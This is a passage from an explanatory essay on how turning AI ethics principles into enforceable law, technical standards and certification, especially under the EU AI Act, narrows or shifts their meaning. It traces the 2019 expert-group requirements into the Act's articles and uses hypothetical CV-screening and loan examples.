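# When codifying AI ethics principles into enforceable rules changes what they mean

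## Principles, rules, standards and certificates

AI ethics principles are general statements of value about how people should build and use artificial intelligence, such as that it should be fair, transparent and overseen by humans. Companies, governments and professional bodies began publishing many lists of such principles in about 2016, and for several years none of the lists were binding. Legislators and standards bodies have since turned parts of them into enforceable laws, technical standards, audit schemes or disciplinary codes. Codification means writing a principle into an enforceable text of this kind. The most prominent example is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024.

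Codifying a principle attaches consequences to it and forces someone to answer questions that a statement of values can leave open, such as which people an AI system must treat fairly, how to measure fairness, and who has to prove what. The answers may preserve the principle's meaning or replace it with something narrower and easier to check. Much depends on the form the norm takes, who writes it, and who decides what it means.

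### From a principle to a certificate

A principle such as "AI should be fair" states an aim without laying down exactly what to do in each case. Anyone can write one, including a company, a ministry or an association of engineers, and the organisation that adopts it usually interprets it too. If a company that sells software for sorting job applicants' CVs adopts this principle and falls short, it faces criticism and perhaps loses some customers, unless its public promise was false enough to break consumer law. The principle can still lead the company to explain rejections to applicants, or to turn away an employer whose job criteria are themselves unjust, although no authority would punish it for doing neither. The part of a principle that goes beyond the punishable minimum is its aspirational content.

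An open legal standard is binding law written in broad terms, such as the duty to take reasonable care. Regulators and courts settle what it means case by case. A legislature or a court writes the standard, a company first has to estimate what it requires, and a judge makes the final decision, often after someone has been harmed. A breach can lead to a fine, damages or an order to take a product off the market.

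The AI Act sets out much of its fairness requirement as requirements for data. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, data for high-risk systems must be examined for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and "appropriate measures" must be taken against those biases. The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. The article does not use the word "fair". In a summary above the article, which has no legal force, the Commission omits the qualifiers and writes that data sets must be "relevant, representative, and free of errors". The summary reads more like a principle than like the law, and the words it omits are the ones a court would spend most of its time on.

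A rule specifies in advance what the law requires, so applying it takes little judgment. A speed limit is a rule, whereas a duty to drive carefully is an open legal standard. Legislatures and agencies write rules, and officials apply them. Disputes tend to be more about the facts than about what the rule means. Breaking a rule carries the penalty the law sets for it.

Fairness can produce rules as well. To find out whether its software marks down applicants of a certain ethnic origin, the CV company needs data on ethnic origin, which European data protection law guards especially strictly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, added an Article 4a to the AI Act that lets providers process such data for this purpose on certain conditions. For example, they may not pass the data to other parties, and they must delete it once they have corrected the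 bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An inspector can check both points without any theory of fairness. (The same article also requires the processing to be "strictly necessary", which is an open legal standard; statutes often mix rules and standards within a paragraph.) The AI Act contains no numerical rule on fairness, but a legislature could write one, for example that the software must shortlist women and men at rates no more than five percentage points apart. Checking would then be simple, but by setting the number the legislature would have decided, for every employer and every kind of job, which of several competing ideas of fairness counts.

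That kind of detail more often appears in a technical standard, a document in which a standards body sets out requirements, methods or processes for a product or an organisation. Committees of experts write standards, and mostly engineers, consultants and auditors interpret them. A standard for the CV software might list which tests for bias to run, on which groups and at what stage of development, and what records to keep. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, so the only consequence of ignoring it may be a lost customer.

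An auditor compares evidence with stated criteria, which may come from a law, a technical standard or the auditing firm's own scheme, and decides how much evidence is enough. In the CV case, an auditor might ask for the records of the bias tests and the name of the person who approved them, or might rerun the tests, which takes much more work. A bad result normally leads to a request for correction. Any legal penalty has to come from the law or contract behind the audit.

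In certification, a third party states in writing that a product, process or organisation meets a given standard. The certifying body can withdraw this statement, and customers and officials rely on it, often without having read the standard. The certificate's value as evidence of fairness depends entirely on what the standard covers. For example, a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, shows that a company runs a management system for AI, not that its software treats applicants fairly. Nor does it establish that the company complies with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new standard.

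### The charters and the charge of ethics washing

The lists of principles that appeared from about 2016 were usually called charters, guidelines or codes. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis on European AI regulation, analysed 436 of them quantitatively. Gornet found that some principles were specific to certain kinds of author while others had spread across the field, and that organisations used charters to communicate and exert influence. The 2019 guidelines from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed, had an unusually direct effect on law. They named seven requirements for "trustworthy" AI, and the group's work influenced the AI Act.

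Critics suspected the charters of ethics washing, the use of ethical statements to look responsible or to avoid regulation without changing conduct. A company may publish principles as advertising, with no thought of legislation, or to persuade legislators that self-regulation is enough. Gornet's finding is consistent with either suspicion but proves neither, because an organisation can advertise a commitment that it also keeps. Establishing ethics washing would require evidence of what the organisation did after publication, which the text of a charter cannot provide.

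The complaint was still a strong argument for binding law, because it held even if everyone acted in good faith. When a company writes and interprets its own principles and faces no penalty for breaking them, outsiders cannot tell a sincere charter from an empty one. Law could have someone other than the company write and interpret the rules, and could add penalties for breaches. The AI Act fully provides the outside author and the penalties, but its arrangements for interpretation are more complicated.

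### How the AI Act works

The Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels. The highest covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second covers high-risk systems, which providers may sell if the systems meet a set of requirements. (A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name.) The third carries only transparency duties; for instance, people using a chatbot must be told that they are dealing with a machine. The Act places no obligations on the remaining systems, which were estimated at the time of the proposal to make up 85% of all AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Their providers may sign up to voluntary codes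 of conduct, so for most AI systems "AI should be fair" remains a principle under the Act rather than an enforceable rule.

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists uses in eight sensitive areas, including education, credit scoring and employment, which covers CV-sorting software. Annex I lists existing EU laws on products such as medical devices, and AI that serves as a safety component in those products can also count as high-risk. In both cases the requirements cover much the same topics as the charters: risk management, data quality, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

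These requirements are deliberately broad. The European Ombudsman explains that since 1985, EU product legislation has set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. These are European technical standards written at the Commission's request, and they gain legal effect in stages. The Commission first sends the European standards bodies a request naming the legal requirements that the standard should cover. For the AI Act, JTC 21, a joint committee of two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards. Its experts come from industry, civil society and universities, and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. The Commission then reviews the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. An annex to the standard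 shows which clause covers which legal requirement.

Once the standard is cited, the law presumes that a system which meets it also meets the requirements it covers. According to the European Commission, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof in practice. If a harmonised standard on data quality exists and the CV company has followed it, an authority that still believes the training data are unrepresentative must disprove conformity. If the company had not followed the standard, it would itself have had to show that its data were "sufficiently representative", with no agreed measure to point to.

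A provider may choose not to follow the standards, and an authority may rebut the presumption. Gornet nevertheless describes such standards as often mandatory in practice, and argues that many of the value choices in European AI regulation are therefore made at the last stage, in the technical standards. This seems right. If the committee picks one measure of bias, that measure becomes the safest reading of Article 10 for everyone who sells in Europe, even if a court would have read the text differently without the standard. The committee's membership therefore matters, and Gornet finds that large multinational companies have outsized representation and influence in the standards bodies. Public access to the process is also in dispute. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, who heads the EU's watchdog for maladministration, pressed for more openness, as the title of the European Ombudsman's *Commission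 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) indicates.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must also put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives the procedures for the Annex III areas. For seven of the eight, including employment, the provider does the assessment itself, under a procedure called "internal control". *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and then verifies the design and development process. The result is a declaration by the provider, which differs from certification because no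 outside body takes part in the assessment.

Biometric systems are the exception within Annex III, because their provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or, where available, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work. For AI inside products that fall under Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the existing product law, which may involve a notified body. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas of Annex III by a later legal act.

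Under the charters, the CV company interpreted its own principle, and it will still be the first to interpret the law. But it must now keep documents that an authority can demand, and the authority can disagree with its interpretation and fine it.

### What applies in December 2026

The Act takes effect in stages. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

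| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the duty on AI literacy, and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the provisions already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by certain systems on the market before August 2026 |
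| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in the products covered by Annex I |

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the new ban, and at €15 million or 3% for failing to mark AI-generated content.

The last two dates in the table are new. The Act originally set August 2026 for the Annex III uses and August 2027 for products, but the EU postponed both through Regulation 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI). The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, wrongly gives its adoption date as 29 May. The regulation records Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June.

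The reasons for the delay help show how much the Act depends on its technical standards. In the preamble, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, legislators blame late standards and guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. The broad requirements had been law for two years by then, but legislators evidently did not think companies could reasonably comply with them on the wording alone. The gap between requirements and standards is still wide. The first harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, was published in the Official Journal only in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

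In December 2026, no provider can yet break Article 10. Article 4a already permits companies to use sensitive data to look for bias in preparation. If the CV company puts its software on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk requirements will apply to that product only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

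## What counts as a change of meaning

Anyone who applies a principle has to add details to it, as a bank does when it chooses how to measure the fairness of a credit model. If every added detail changed the principle's meaning, codifying it would always change its meaning, but so would applying it without any law.

In a 1972 essay in The New York Review of Books on how judges should read the broad clauses of the US Constitution, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished between a concept and a conception of it. Suppose a parent tells the children not to treat others unfairly. The parent has some examples in mind but would not accept that the instruction covers only those. The children will meet situations the parent never thought of, and one of them may even persuade the parent that an act among the examples was fair after all. The parent would then say that the instruction had been right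 and the example wrong. In Dworkin's terms, the parent has appealed to the concept of fairness and left the children to develop a conception of it, meaning a particular theory of what makes acts unfair. A parent who dictates the answers to controversial cases, or tells the children to settle them by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, has laid down one conception. Dworkin thought this was a different kind of instruction, not just a more detailed one.

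A company that picks a measure of fairness for one product is still applying the principle of fairness if it would drop the measure when someone showed that it produced unfair results. The principle's meaning begins to shift once the company has to meet the measure regardless of such evidence.

### Five ways a text can depart from its principle

A codified text may cover fewer cases than the principle, replace it with a measurable stand-in, fix its content at one date, give a different body the power to interpret it, or require a minimum where the principle called for a best effort. One text can do several of these at once.

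A change of meaning is easiest to spot when the rule leaves out cases that the principle covers. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded military uses. Anderson calls this exclusion arbitrary in *Some Ethical Reflections on the EU AI Act*. There may be good reasons for it, such as limits on what the EU can regulate. But the principle that AI should be safe still covers military uses, since a weapon that picks the wrong target is unsafe whoever regulates it.

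Rules can also cover too much. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains that rules cover too much or too little because they generalise from their purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and allows some irresponsible adults. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign excludes a well-behaved guide dog and, read literally, allows a bear. Such rules are over-inclusive where they catch harmless cases and under-inclusive where they miss harmful ones. If the waiter may admit the guide dog because the sign's purpose does not apply, the sign is only a rule of thumb. For Schauer, it becomes a rule to the extent that people treat its wording as a reason to act even where the wording defeats the purpose. The EU's strict limits on using data about ethnic origin were over-inclusive in this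 sense, since they hindered the bias checks that Article 4a of the AI Act now permits.

A rule can change a principle's meaning by putting a measurable target in its place. Suppose a technical standard treats hiring software as fair if it shortlists men and women at equal rates. Moraes (2026), in *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection*, reports research finding that a model usually cannot satisfy group-based and individual-based notions of fairness at the same time. The software could therefore achieve equal rates while treating two equally qualified applicants differently. Equal rates may still be a good guide to fairness in most cases, but they have replaced the principle if the company keeps pursuing them in cases where they are a bad guide.

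*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992), an economic analysis, distinguishes rules from standards mainly by when someone decides what the law requires. A rule gets its content before people act, and an open legal standard (Kaplow's "standard") gets it afterwards. How detailed the law is is a separate question, because a rule can be very simple and a court applying an open legal standard can weigh many factors. Content fixed early goes out of date. Anderson notes that the Commission promised "a single future-proof definition" of AI in its proposal, and takes this to mean a definition that would never need to develop. Whether it could have worked depended on how well people in 2021 could foresee later systems.

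Computer code can fix a rule's content more rigidly than a statute can. Hildebrandt, in *Freezing the Future and Scaling the Past*, gives the example of a system that stops benefit payments whenever it flags someone as a probable fraudster, using a threshold its developers set in advance. A claimant with an unusual but honest pattern of income loses the money first and has to contest the decision afterwards.

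Meaning can also change while the wording stays the same, because someone else now interprets it. The doctors at a hospital may have decided for themselves what "human oversight" of a diagnostic AI system involves. Once the phrase is law, an authority and eventually a court can overrule them. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, showed why legal rules need interpretation. A rule that forbids vehicles in a park plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the plain cases the core of a word's settled meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. He argued that logic alone cannot settle the debatable cases, so somebody has to take responsibility for deciding them. A doctor who glances at the AI system's output for two seconds before signing it off is probably in the penumbra of "oversight".

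In ethics, nobody has authority to make such a decision final. People can contest readings of both legal and ethical norms, but a court can end a legal dispute. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt calls this difference closure and devotes the last chapter of *Law for Computer Scientists and Other Folk* to it. COHUBICOL's *Conclusions*, from Hildebrandt's research project, pairs the chance to contest a legal decision with the need for an independent court to close the matter. Moraes, who follows Hildebrandt, counts closure as one of law's advantages over ethics because it lets people plan their lives. Closure does have that advantage, but it also makes one reading prevail over all the others. After the final judgment, a doctor may still believe the court misunderstood oversight, but the hospital has to follow the judgment.

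The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller described the difference between a minimum and a best effort in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He separated a morality of duty, which sets the basic requirements of life in society, from a morality of aspiration, which concerns excellence and the fullest use of human powers. Borrowing a comparison from Adam Smith, he likened duties to the rules of grammar and aspirations to the looser principles of good writing. Someone who misses an aspiration has fallen short but, unlike someone who breaks a duty, has not done wrong. Fuller placed both on one scale, with a pointer marking where duty stops, and held that the law has to draw on the morality of duty because it cannot compel people to be excellent.

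A company that aspires to transparency might tell its chatbot's users what the system does badly and when to ask a person instead. The AI Act's duty for chatbots is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. A company can completely fulfil that duty, but it can always do more towards the aspiration. Van der Burg's *The Morality of Aspiration* shows how small the step from aspiration to duty can be. A Dutch law on medical treatment required "the care of a good caregiver", which van der Burg reads as a call to do more than the minimum. Late in the parliamentary debate, legislators added that doctors and courts should interpret the phrase according to the "professional standard". Van der Burg thinks this amendment turned the aspiration into a duty, although the original phrase remained.

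### Whether codification has to change the meaning

One can argue that making a principle enforceable unavoidably narrows its meaning. Reasonable people read principles differently, but an authority cannot fairly punish a company under a norm whose meaning nobody has settled. Enforcement therefore requires settling the principle's meaning, which rules out some of those reasonable readings.

Principles are open to interpretation, but less so than this argument suggests. If a CV filter rejects every applicant with a foreign-sounding surname because the employer dislikes foreigners, it is unfair on any reading. Fuller argued that people can recognise plain injustice without agreeing on perfect justice, just as someone asked to pass a hammer knows that a screwdriver will not do, even without knowing what the job is. A law confined to plain cases would exclude no reasonable reading of fairness,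 but it would not address the hard cases.

Even that law needs careful drafting. Fuller disputed Hart's idea that words have a core of meaning that stays much the same across contexts. His example was a truck in perfect working order, set up as a memorial in a park that banned vehicles. Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the ban covered the truck without asking what the ban was for. A ban on software that sorts people by surname would raise the same difficulty if a charity used surnames to find newly arrived families who might want a translator. We could tell that the employer's filter was unfair because the example included its purpose. If drafters mention surnames but leave out the purpose, the law will also cover the charity.

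The claim that enforcement needs determinate content is the weakest part of the argument. A court can decide a case even if no text settled the matter beforehand. American courts, for example, enforce constitutional clauses on "equal protection of the laws" and "cruel and unusual" punishment. Schauer imagines a police officer whose only instruction is to "ensure safe driving". The officer can still stop a car, although drivers have to guess what the officer will think unsafe.

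People can easily confuse enforceable norms with specific ones because the word "principle" covers several properties. Sherwin cites a later article in which Schauer separates three of them: how specific a norm is, how canonical it is (roughly, whether it has an authoritative wording), and how much weight it carries. A legislature can give fairness an official wording and back it with heavy fines, yet leave it as unspecific as it was in a company's charter.

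Legislatures often choose to be more specific, and Kaplow's analysis suggests why. A specific rule costs more to write, but an open legal standard costs more to use, because each company and each court has to work out what it means. When many companies face the same question, it is cheaper for the legislature to answer it once. EU legislators faced this pressure to be specific when they postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The pressure is strong, but it comes from cost and predictability, and enforcement does not itself require lawmakers to be more specific.

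On Dworkin's reading of the Constitution, courts can give each case a definite answer and still leave the principle open to reinterpretation, even though every judgment adds some determinate content and later courts tend to follow earlier ones. Capital punishment was normal when the clause on cruel punishment became law, yet Dworkin argued that a court could later find it cruel and still be enforcing the same clause. The court would be replacing one conception of cruelty with a better one, as the parent does when the children win an argument. Finding out whether courts use this freedom would require looking at their actual rulings on broad principles.

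The argument's last step, that determinate content excludes reasonable readings, is true where the readings conflict. Van der Burg illustrates this with the ideal of justice. Someone might first interpret justice to mean that everyone should have the means for a decent life, then adopt the principle of helping people in need, then make it a rule to give away ten per cent of income, and finally send 500 guilders to a particular charity. Van der Burg calls the first step an "unavoidable choice", because an uninterpreted ideal cannot guide anyone. Other interpretations of justice still remain valid.

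How much a rule excludes depends partly on whether it sets a minimum standard or a fixed target. A bank that must keep the gap in approval rates between two groups below a set limit can still pursue other ideas of fairness, as long as they don't push the gap above that limit. If the other idea is that applicants with the same finances should get the same answer, the two may conflict, and lawmakers have then chosen one idea of fairness over the other. The general argument therefore holds for rules that settle a disputed question in advance, but not for every enforceable text.

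### Whether the principle survives beside the law

Even when a law adopts one view of fairness over others, it is hard to see how this could change what fairness means. A driving age of sixteen has not led anyone to think that sixteen-year-olds are responsible by definition. People who want a different age argue from what responsible driving involves, so they evidently still have that idea. More generally, nobody can complain that a rule is too narrow without a wider principle to compare it with, so critics who say the AI Act has narrowed fairness must still have the wider idea. On this view, the five kinds of change are only differences between a law and a principle. The principle remains unchanged alongside the law, and anyone may go on following it.

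The philosopher Luciano Floridi's division between hard and soft ethics gives this objection a practical form. Poe explains in *Going Beyond the Law or Back Again?* that hard ethics shapes the law, through legislation or the opinions of judges. Soft ethics concerns what people should do "over and above" existing regulation once they comply with it. A company that has met the AI Act's requirements on bias has dealt with the part of fairness that became law, and the rest of fairness can still guide it. The High-Level Expert Group relied on Floridi's idea in its 2019 guidelines, which held that ethical principles go beyond legal compliance.

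A statute cannot abolish a concept, as the objection says, but a principle affects what companies do only if people use it. After codification they may stop using it to judge the rule, partly because looking up a rule takes less effort than working out what is fair. Kaplow expects conduct to follow the content of the law more closely when people can find it out easily, which also counts in favour of rules, since a vague principle may have had little effect in the first place. A decision by a court or an authority also ends the argument for most practical purposes, and new employees may learn the word "fair" from the compliance manual. Inside such a company, "fair" could come to mean "within the permitted gap", even if everyone outside kept using the word as before.

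Soft ethics offers less protection against this than it seems to. By definition, it adds to regulation without opposing it or trying to change it. A company could give rejected applicants far more help than the law requires and never ask whether the law's fairness measure was a good one. That question belongs to hard ethics, and the people best placed to raise it are often those who apply the measure every day. If they consider the question settled once the law passes, the principle guides only what companies do voluntarily beyond the law.

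Poe finds a further difficulty in the EU's own documents. The European Parliament wanted high-risk AI systems to comply with both legal obligations and ethical principles, and wanted certificates of ethical compliance. If the law makes compliance with ethical principles compulsory, they become legal obligations too, and it is unclear what remains "over and above" the law. Poe was writing about the proposed Act, but the worry applies to any scheme that certifies a system as ethical, because buyers may take the certificate to mean that nothing more is needed.

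Experiments on how people read rules provide some evidence of how often they lose sight of the principle. The objection and the reply can both be correct, one about the concept and the other about its use. The use matters more for someone whose job application or loan depends on an AI system.

### The differing-answers test

A principle and the rule based on it usually give the same answer, so an observer cannot tell which of them people are following. The test is to find a case where the answers differ and see which answer the people bound by the rule follow.

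In a hypothetical example, a bank uses an AI model to decide on small business loans. Its principle is that people should be able to understand decisions that affect them. A new law turns this principle into a rule that requires the bank to send a notice within ten days of a refusal and keep a copy. The notice must name the model, give the four factors that lowered the applicant's score the most, and identify the employee who reviewed the result.

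A self-employed roofer applies for a loan to buy a van. Three days later, a refusal notice arrives listing the factors as "inflow volatility", "thin file", "elevated utilisation" and "segment 14". All four are accurate, the notice includes the employee's name, and the bank has archived a copy. But the roofer cannot tell that the model treated the usual lack of work in winter as a sign of financial trouble, or that another year's accounts might have changed the result. The bank has fully met the rule but failed the principle, because the rule accepts a list of factors in place of understanding and the bank's duty ends when it sends the letter.

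The roofer calls the bank to ask what the notice means. If an employee explains the problem with the winter months, and the bank then starts adding a plain-language page to its notices, the principle still guides the bank. If the employee replies that the notice was complete and on time, and closes the complaint, the bank is following only the rule.

Conduct alone can mislead, though, because people sometimes have good reason to follow a rule that gives the wrong answer. Alexander (1991), in *The Gap*, argues that there can always be a gap between what a person has most reason to do and what there is reason for the rules to require. A bank might forbid its staff to improvise explanations because some of them would get the facts wrong. An employee who obeys this policy but tells a manager that the notices are useless to most applicants is still judging the rule by the principle. An employee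 who says the decision was transparent because the bank sent the notice has let the rule define "transparent". Both treat the roofer in the same way, so we have to look at how they explain themselves and whether anyone tries to change the notice. The evidence that the meaning has changed is stronger where the bank was free to add a plain explanation and could easily have done so, but nobody thought of it.

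The result can also vary within one organisation. The developers who label the factors may never see a complaint, while branch staff hear several a week and know that the notices explain nothing. An authority could also change the result by deciding that a "factor" counts only if the applicant can understand it. The principle and the rule would then lead to the same judgement of the roofer's letter, and an observer would have to look for another case in which they differ.

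The roofer's letter alone can't show whether the law is to blame for a bad result, because the same letter could follow from different past practices at the bank. If the bank used to send one-line refusals, the roofer has gained something from codification, since the roofer at least learns from the notice that income was part of the problem. If loan officers used to call applicants to discuss a refusal, and stopped when the notice became compulsory, the rule has displaced a practice that served the principle better.

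## From seven ethical requirements to the articles of the EU AI Act

The drafters of the AI Act started from a 2019 ethical text that is still publicly available, and drafts survive from most stages of the five years that followed. We can therefore compare the ethical text's requirements with the law's, and can often tell at which stage part of the text was dropped.

The seven ethical requirements come from the guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. A draft from December 2018 received more than 500 comments, and the final version was published on 8 April 2019 (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019). *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Ó Fathaigh, 2019) summarises the three chapters. The guidelines begin with four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention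 of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can find out how a system works and why it reached a decision. They then set out the seven requirements, which are more concrete and range from human oversight to accountability, and end with a list of questions that developers can use to check their own systems.

### The red lines the experts gave up

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of four ethicists in the group of 52. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, recounts the drafting largely from his side. The group asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, they proposed ruling out research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated facial identification, and AI systems that hide what they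 are. Industry representatives, who made up half the group counting the lobbying associations, then pressed for the term to be removed. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version, which describes tensions between principles that companies should weigh and document. Metzinger had told the European Parliament this three weeks before publication, in the slides for *AI at the service of society* (2019).

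Metzinger is not a neutral witness, since his draft lost. But Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, who also sat in the group, gave a similar account and named the head of the lobbying association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment, as a driving force. Pressure for cuts also came from outside industry. A section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become conscious or escape human control, shrank to a footnote after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw.

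Metzinger's complaint that the guidelines contain no non-negotiable principles goes slightly too far. greentfrapp (2019), in *European Commission’s Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes a passage under which certain fundamental rights, including human dignity, are "absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise". But the group gave up a list of AI uses that violate those rights. Because the guidelines leave a company to judge whether its own products violate dignity, it can sincerely agree that dignity is absolute and still sell facial recognition to the police.

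In op-ed extracts reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the result a compromise "of which I am not proud" but also the best text in the world on the subject. He thought only the next European Commission could still draw convincing red lines. The digital rights organisation Access Now also urged the Commission to draw them.

### From the guidelines to a bill

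After a trial with companies, the expert group finished its list of self-assessment questions in July 2020. The list kept all seven headings, but the Commission had already begun to choose among them. Its White Paper of February 2020, a consultation document that outlined a future law, proposed binding requirements for high-risk AI on training data, record-keeping, information, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. It added special conditions for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces). It proposed no binding requirement on societal and environmental well-being.

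Metzinger and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, both members of the expert group, objected in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. According to a summary by Peschl, they found almost no ethical dimension in the White Paper.

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 turned the White Paper's headings into articles on high-risk systems, but left environmental sustainability and the diversity of development teams to voluntary codes of conduct. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its position in December 2022. *The Evolution of the Draft European Union AI Act* (Fessenko, 2023) found that the Council largely accepted the proposal, while the European Parliament revised it heavily in June 2023.

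The three institutions then negotiated in closed meetings called trilogues and announced a deal in December 2023. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act* (2023) points out that they agreed only on "principles" for the last disputed topics and left the wording to later technical talks. Parliament adopted the finished text on 13 March 2024.

### Where each requirement went

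The table traces the seven requirements of 2019 to the Act as adopted in 2024. Articles 9 to 17, 26 and 27 apply only to high-risk systems.

| Requirement of 2019 | Main articles | What the Act kept | What it dropped or narrowed | What went to recitals or voluntary codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 5, 14, 26 | Human oversight; a ban on harmful manipulation | A general aim of supporting people's own decisions | AI as "a tool that serves people" (Recital 27) |
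| Technical robustness and safety | 9, 15 | Risk management, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Duties for most systems outside the high-risk group | Voluntary use of the high-risk requirements |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Quality and management of data | Privacy as a separate duty, since data protection law already covers it | General definition (Recital 27) |
| Transparency | 11–13, 50, 86 | Documentation, logs, instructions, notice that a chatbot is a machine, explanation of some decisions | Explanations for people affected by other systems | Explainability as a general aim (Recital 27) |
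| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10, 16, 27 | Checks for bias in data; accessibility for people with disabilities; some assessments of effects on rights | Fairness beyond what the law already prohibits | Inclusive design and diverse teams |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 53 | Energy figures in the documentation of general-purpose models | Any duty to limit the energy use or social effects of a system | Environmental sustainability |
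| Accountability | 17, 26, 99 | Quality management, assigned responsibilities, fines | Compensation for harm, which other laws govern | The word alone, without a definition (Recital 27) |

All seven requirements survived at least in part, and some gained legal force. Companies could ignore the 2019 guidelines without penalty, but from December 2027 they will risk a fine for neglecting human oversight. The Act cut the most from requirements that concerned people or things other than the company that buys the system.

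Explicability is a mixed case. Klöver and Fanta quote the guidelines as saying that people should be able to demand an explanation when an AI system has a decisive impact on their lives. According to greentfrapp, the guidelines made the amount of explanation depend on the context and on how much damage a wrong output could do. The Act provides different information to different audiences. Authorities can demand technical documentation, and the company that uses the system gets instructions that help it interpret the output. A person affected by a decision has a right under Article 86 to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision, but only if the decision rests on certain high-risk systems and significantly affects the person.

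Parliament had wanted explanations to take into account the knowledge of "the average consumer or individual", according to its amendments on EUR-Lex. That wording would have given the roofer an easy case against "segment 14". Under Article 86, the roofer could still argue that such a label is not meaningful, and a court might well agree, because "meaningful" is an open legal standard. Here the principle covers less than it did, but it keeps much of its meaning where it applies, and the roofer can now sue over it.

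Societal and environmental well-being fared worst. In 2019 the expert group wanted developers to treat society and the environment as stakeholders throughout a system's life. Parliament tried to make part of this binding. Under its proposal, providers of high-risk systems would have documented how much energy a system used in development and was likely to use in operation, and the Commission would have developed a common way to measure it. Sustainability targets might "eventually" have followed. The adopted Act requires energy figures only for general-purpose models. Providers must also report serious incidents, which include harm to the environment. That would cover an AI system at a chemical plant causing a river to be poisoned, but not the electricity and water the system uses every day.

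The fairness principle itself changed between the 2019 guidelines and the Act. Ó Fathaigh's summary of the guidelines says that developers must avoid "unfair bias". In Parliament's amendments, and later in the Act's Recital 27, the principle covers "unfair biases that are prohibited by Union or national law". Suppose the CV software marks down applicants from poor neighbourhoods. EU law on discrimination at work protects people on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, age and disability, but it does not list poverty. Unless the neighbourhoods also differ in, say, ethnic origin, the bias may be lawful and so fall outside the fairness principle as the recital defines it. A reader who compares Article 10 with the 2019 wording can see this gap, but one who compares it with the recital would find little missing, because the drafters had already limited the principle to unlawful bias.

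How to measure even the prohibited kind of bias is a question the legislators left to the standards committees.

### The article that disappeared

Parliament's most ambitious attempt to keep the principles in the law was a proposed Article 4a, titled "General principles applicable to all AI systems". Everyone subject to the Act, from providers to importers, would have had to make "their best efforts" to develop and use AI in line with six principles, which were the seven requirements of 2019 minus accountability. Unlike the articles on high-risk systems, the duty would have covered systems that the Act otherwise leaves unregulated, such as spam filters and shopping recommendations. It would also have required people to aim at something without setting a minimum, which is close to what Fuller thought the law could not do.

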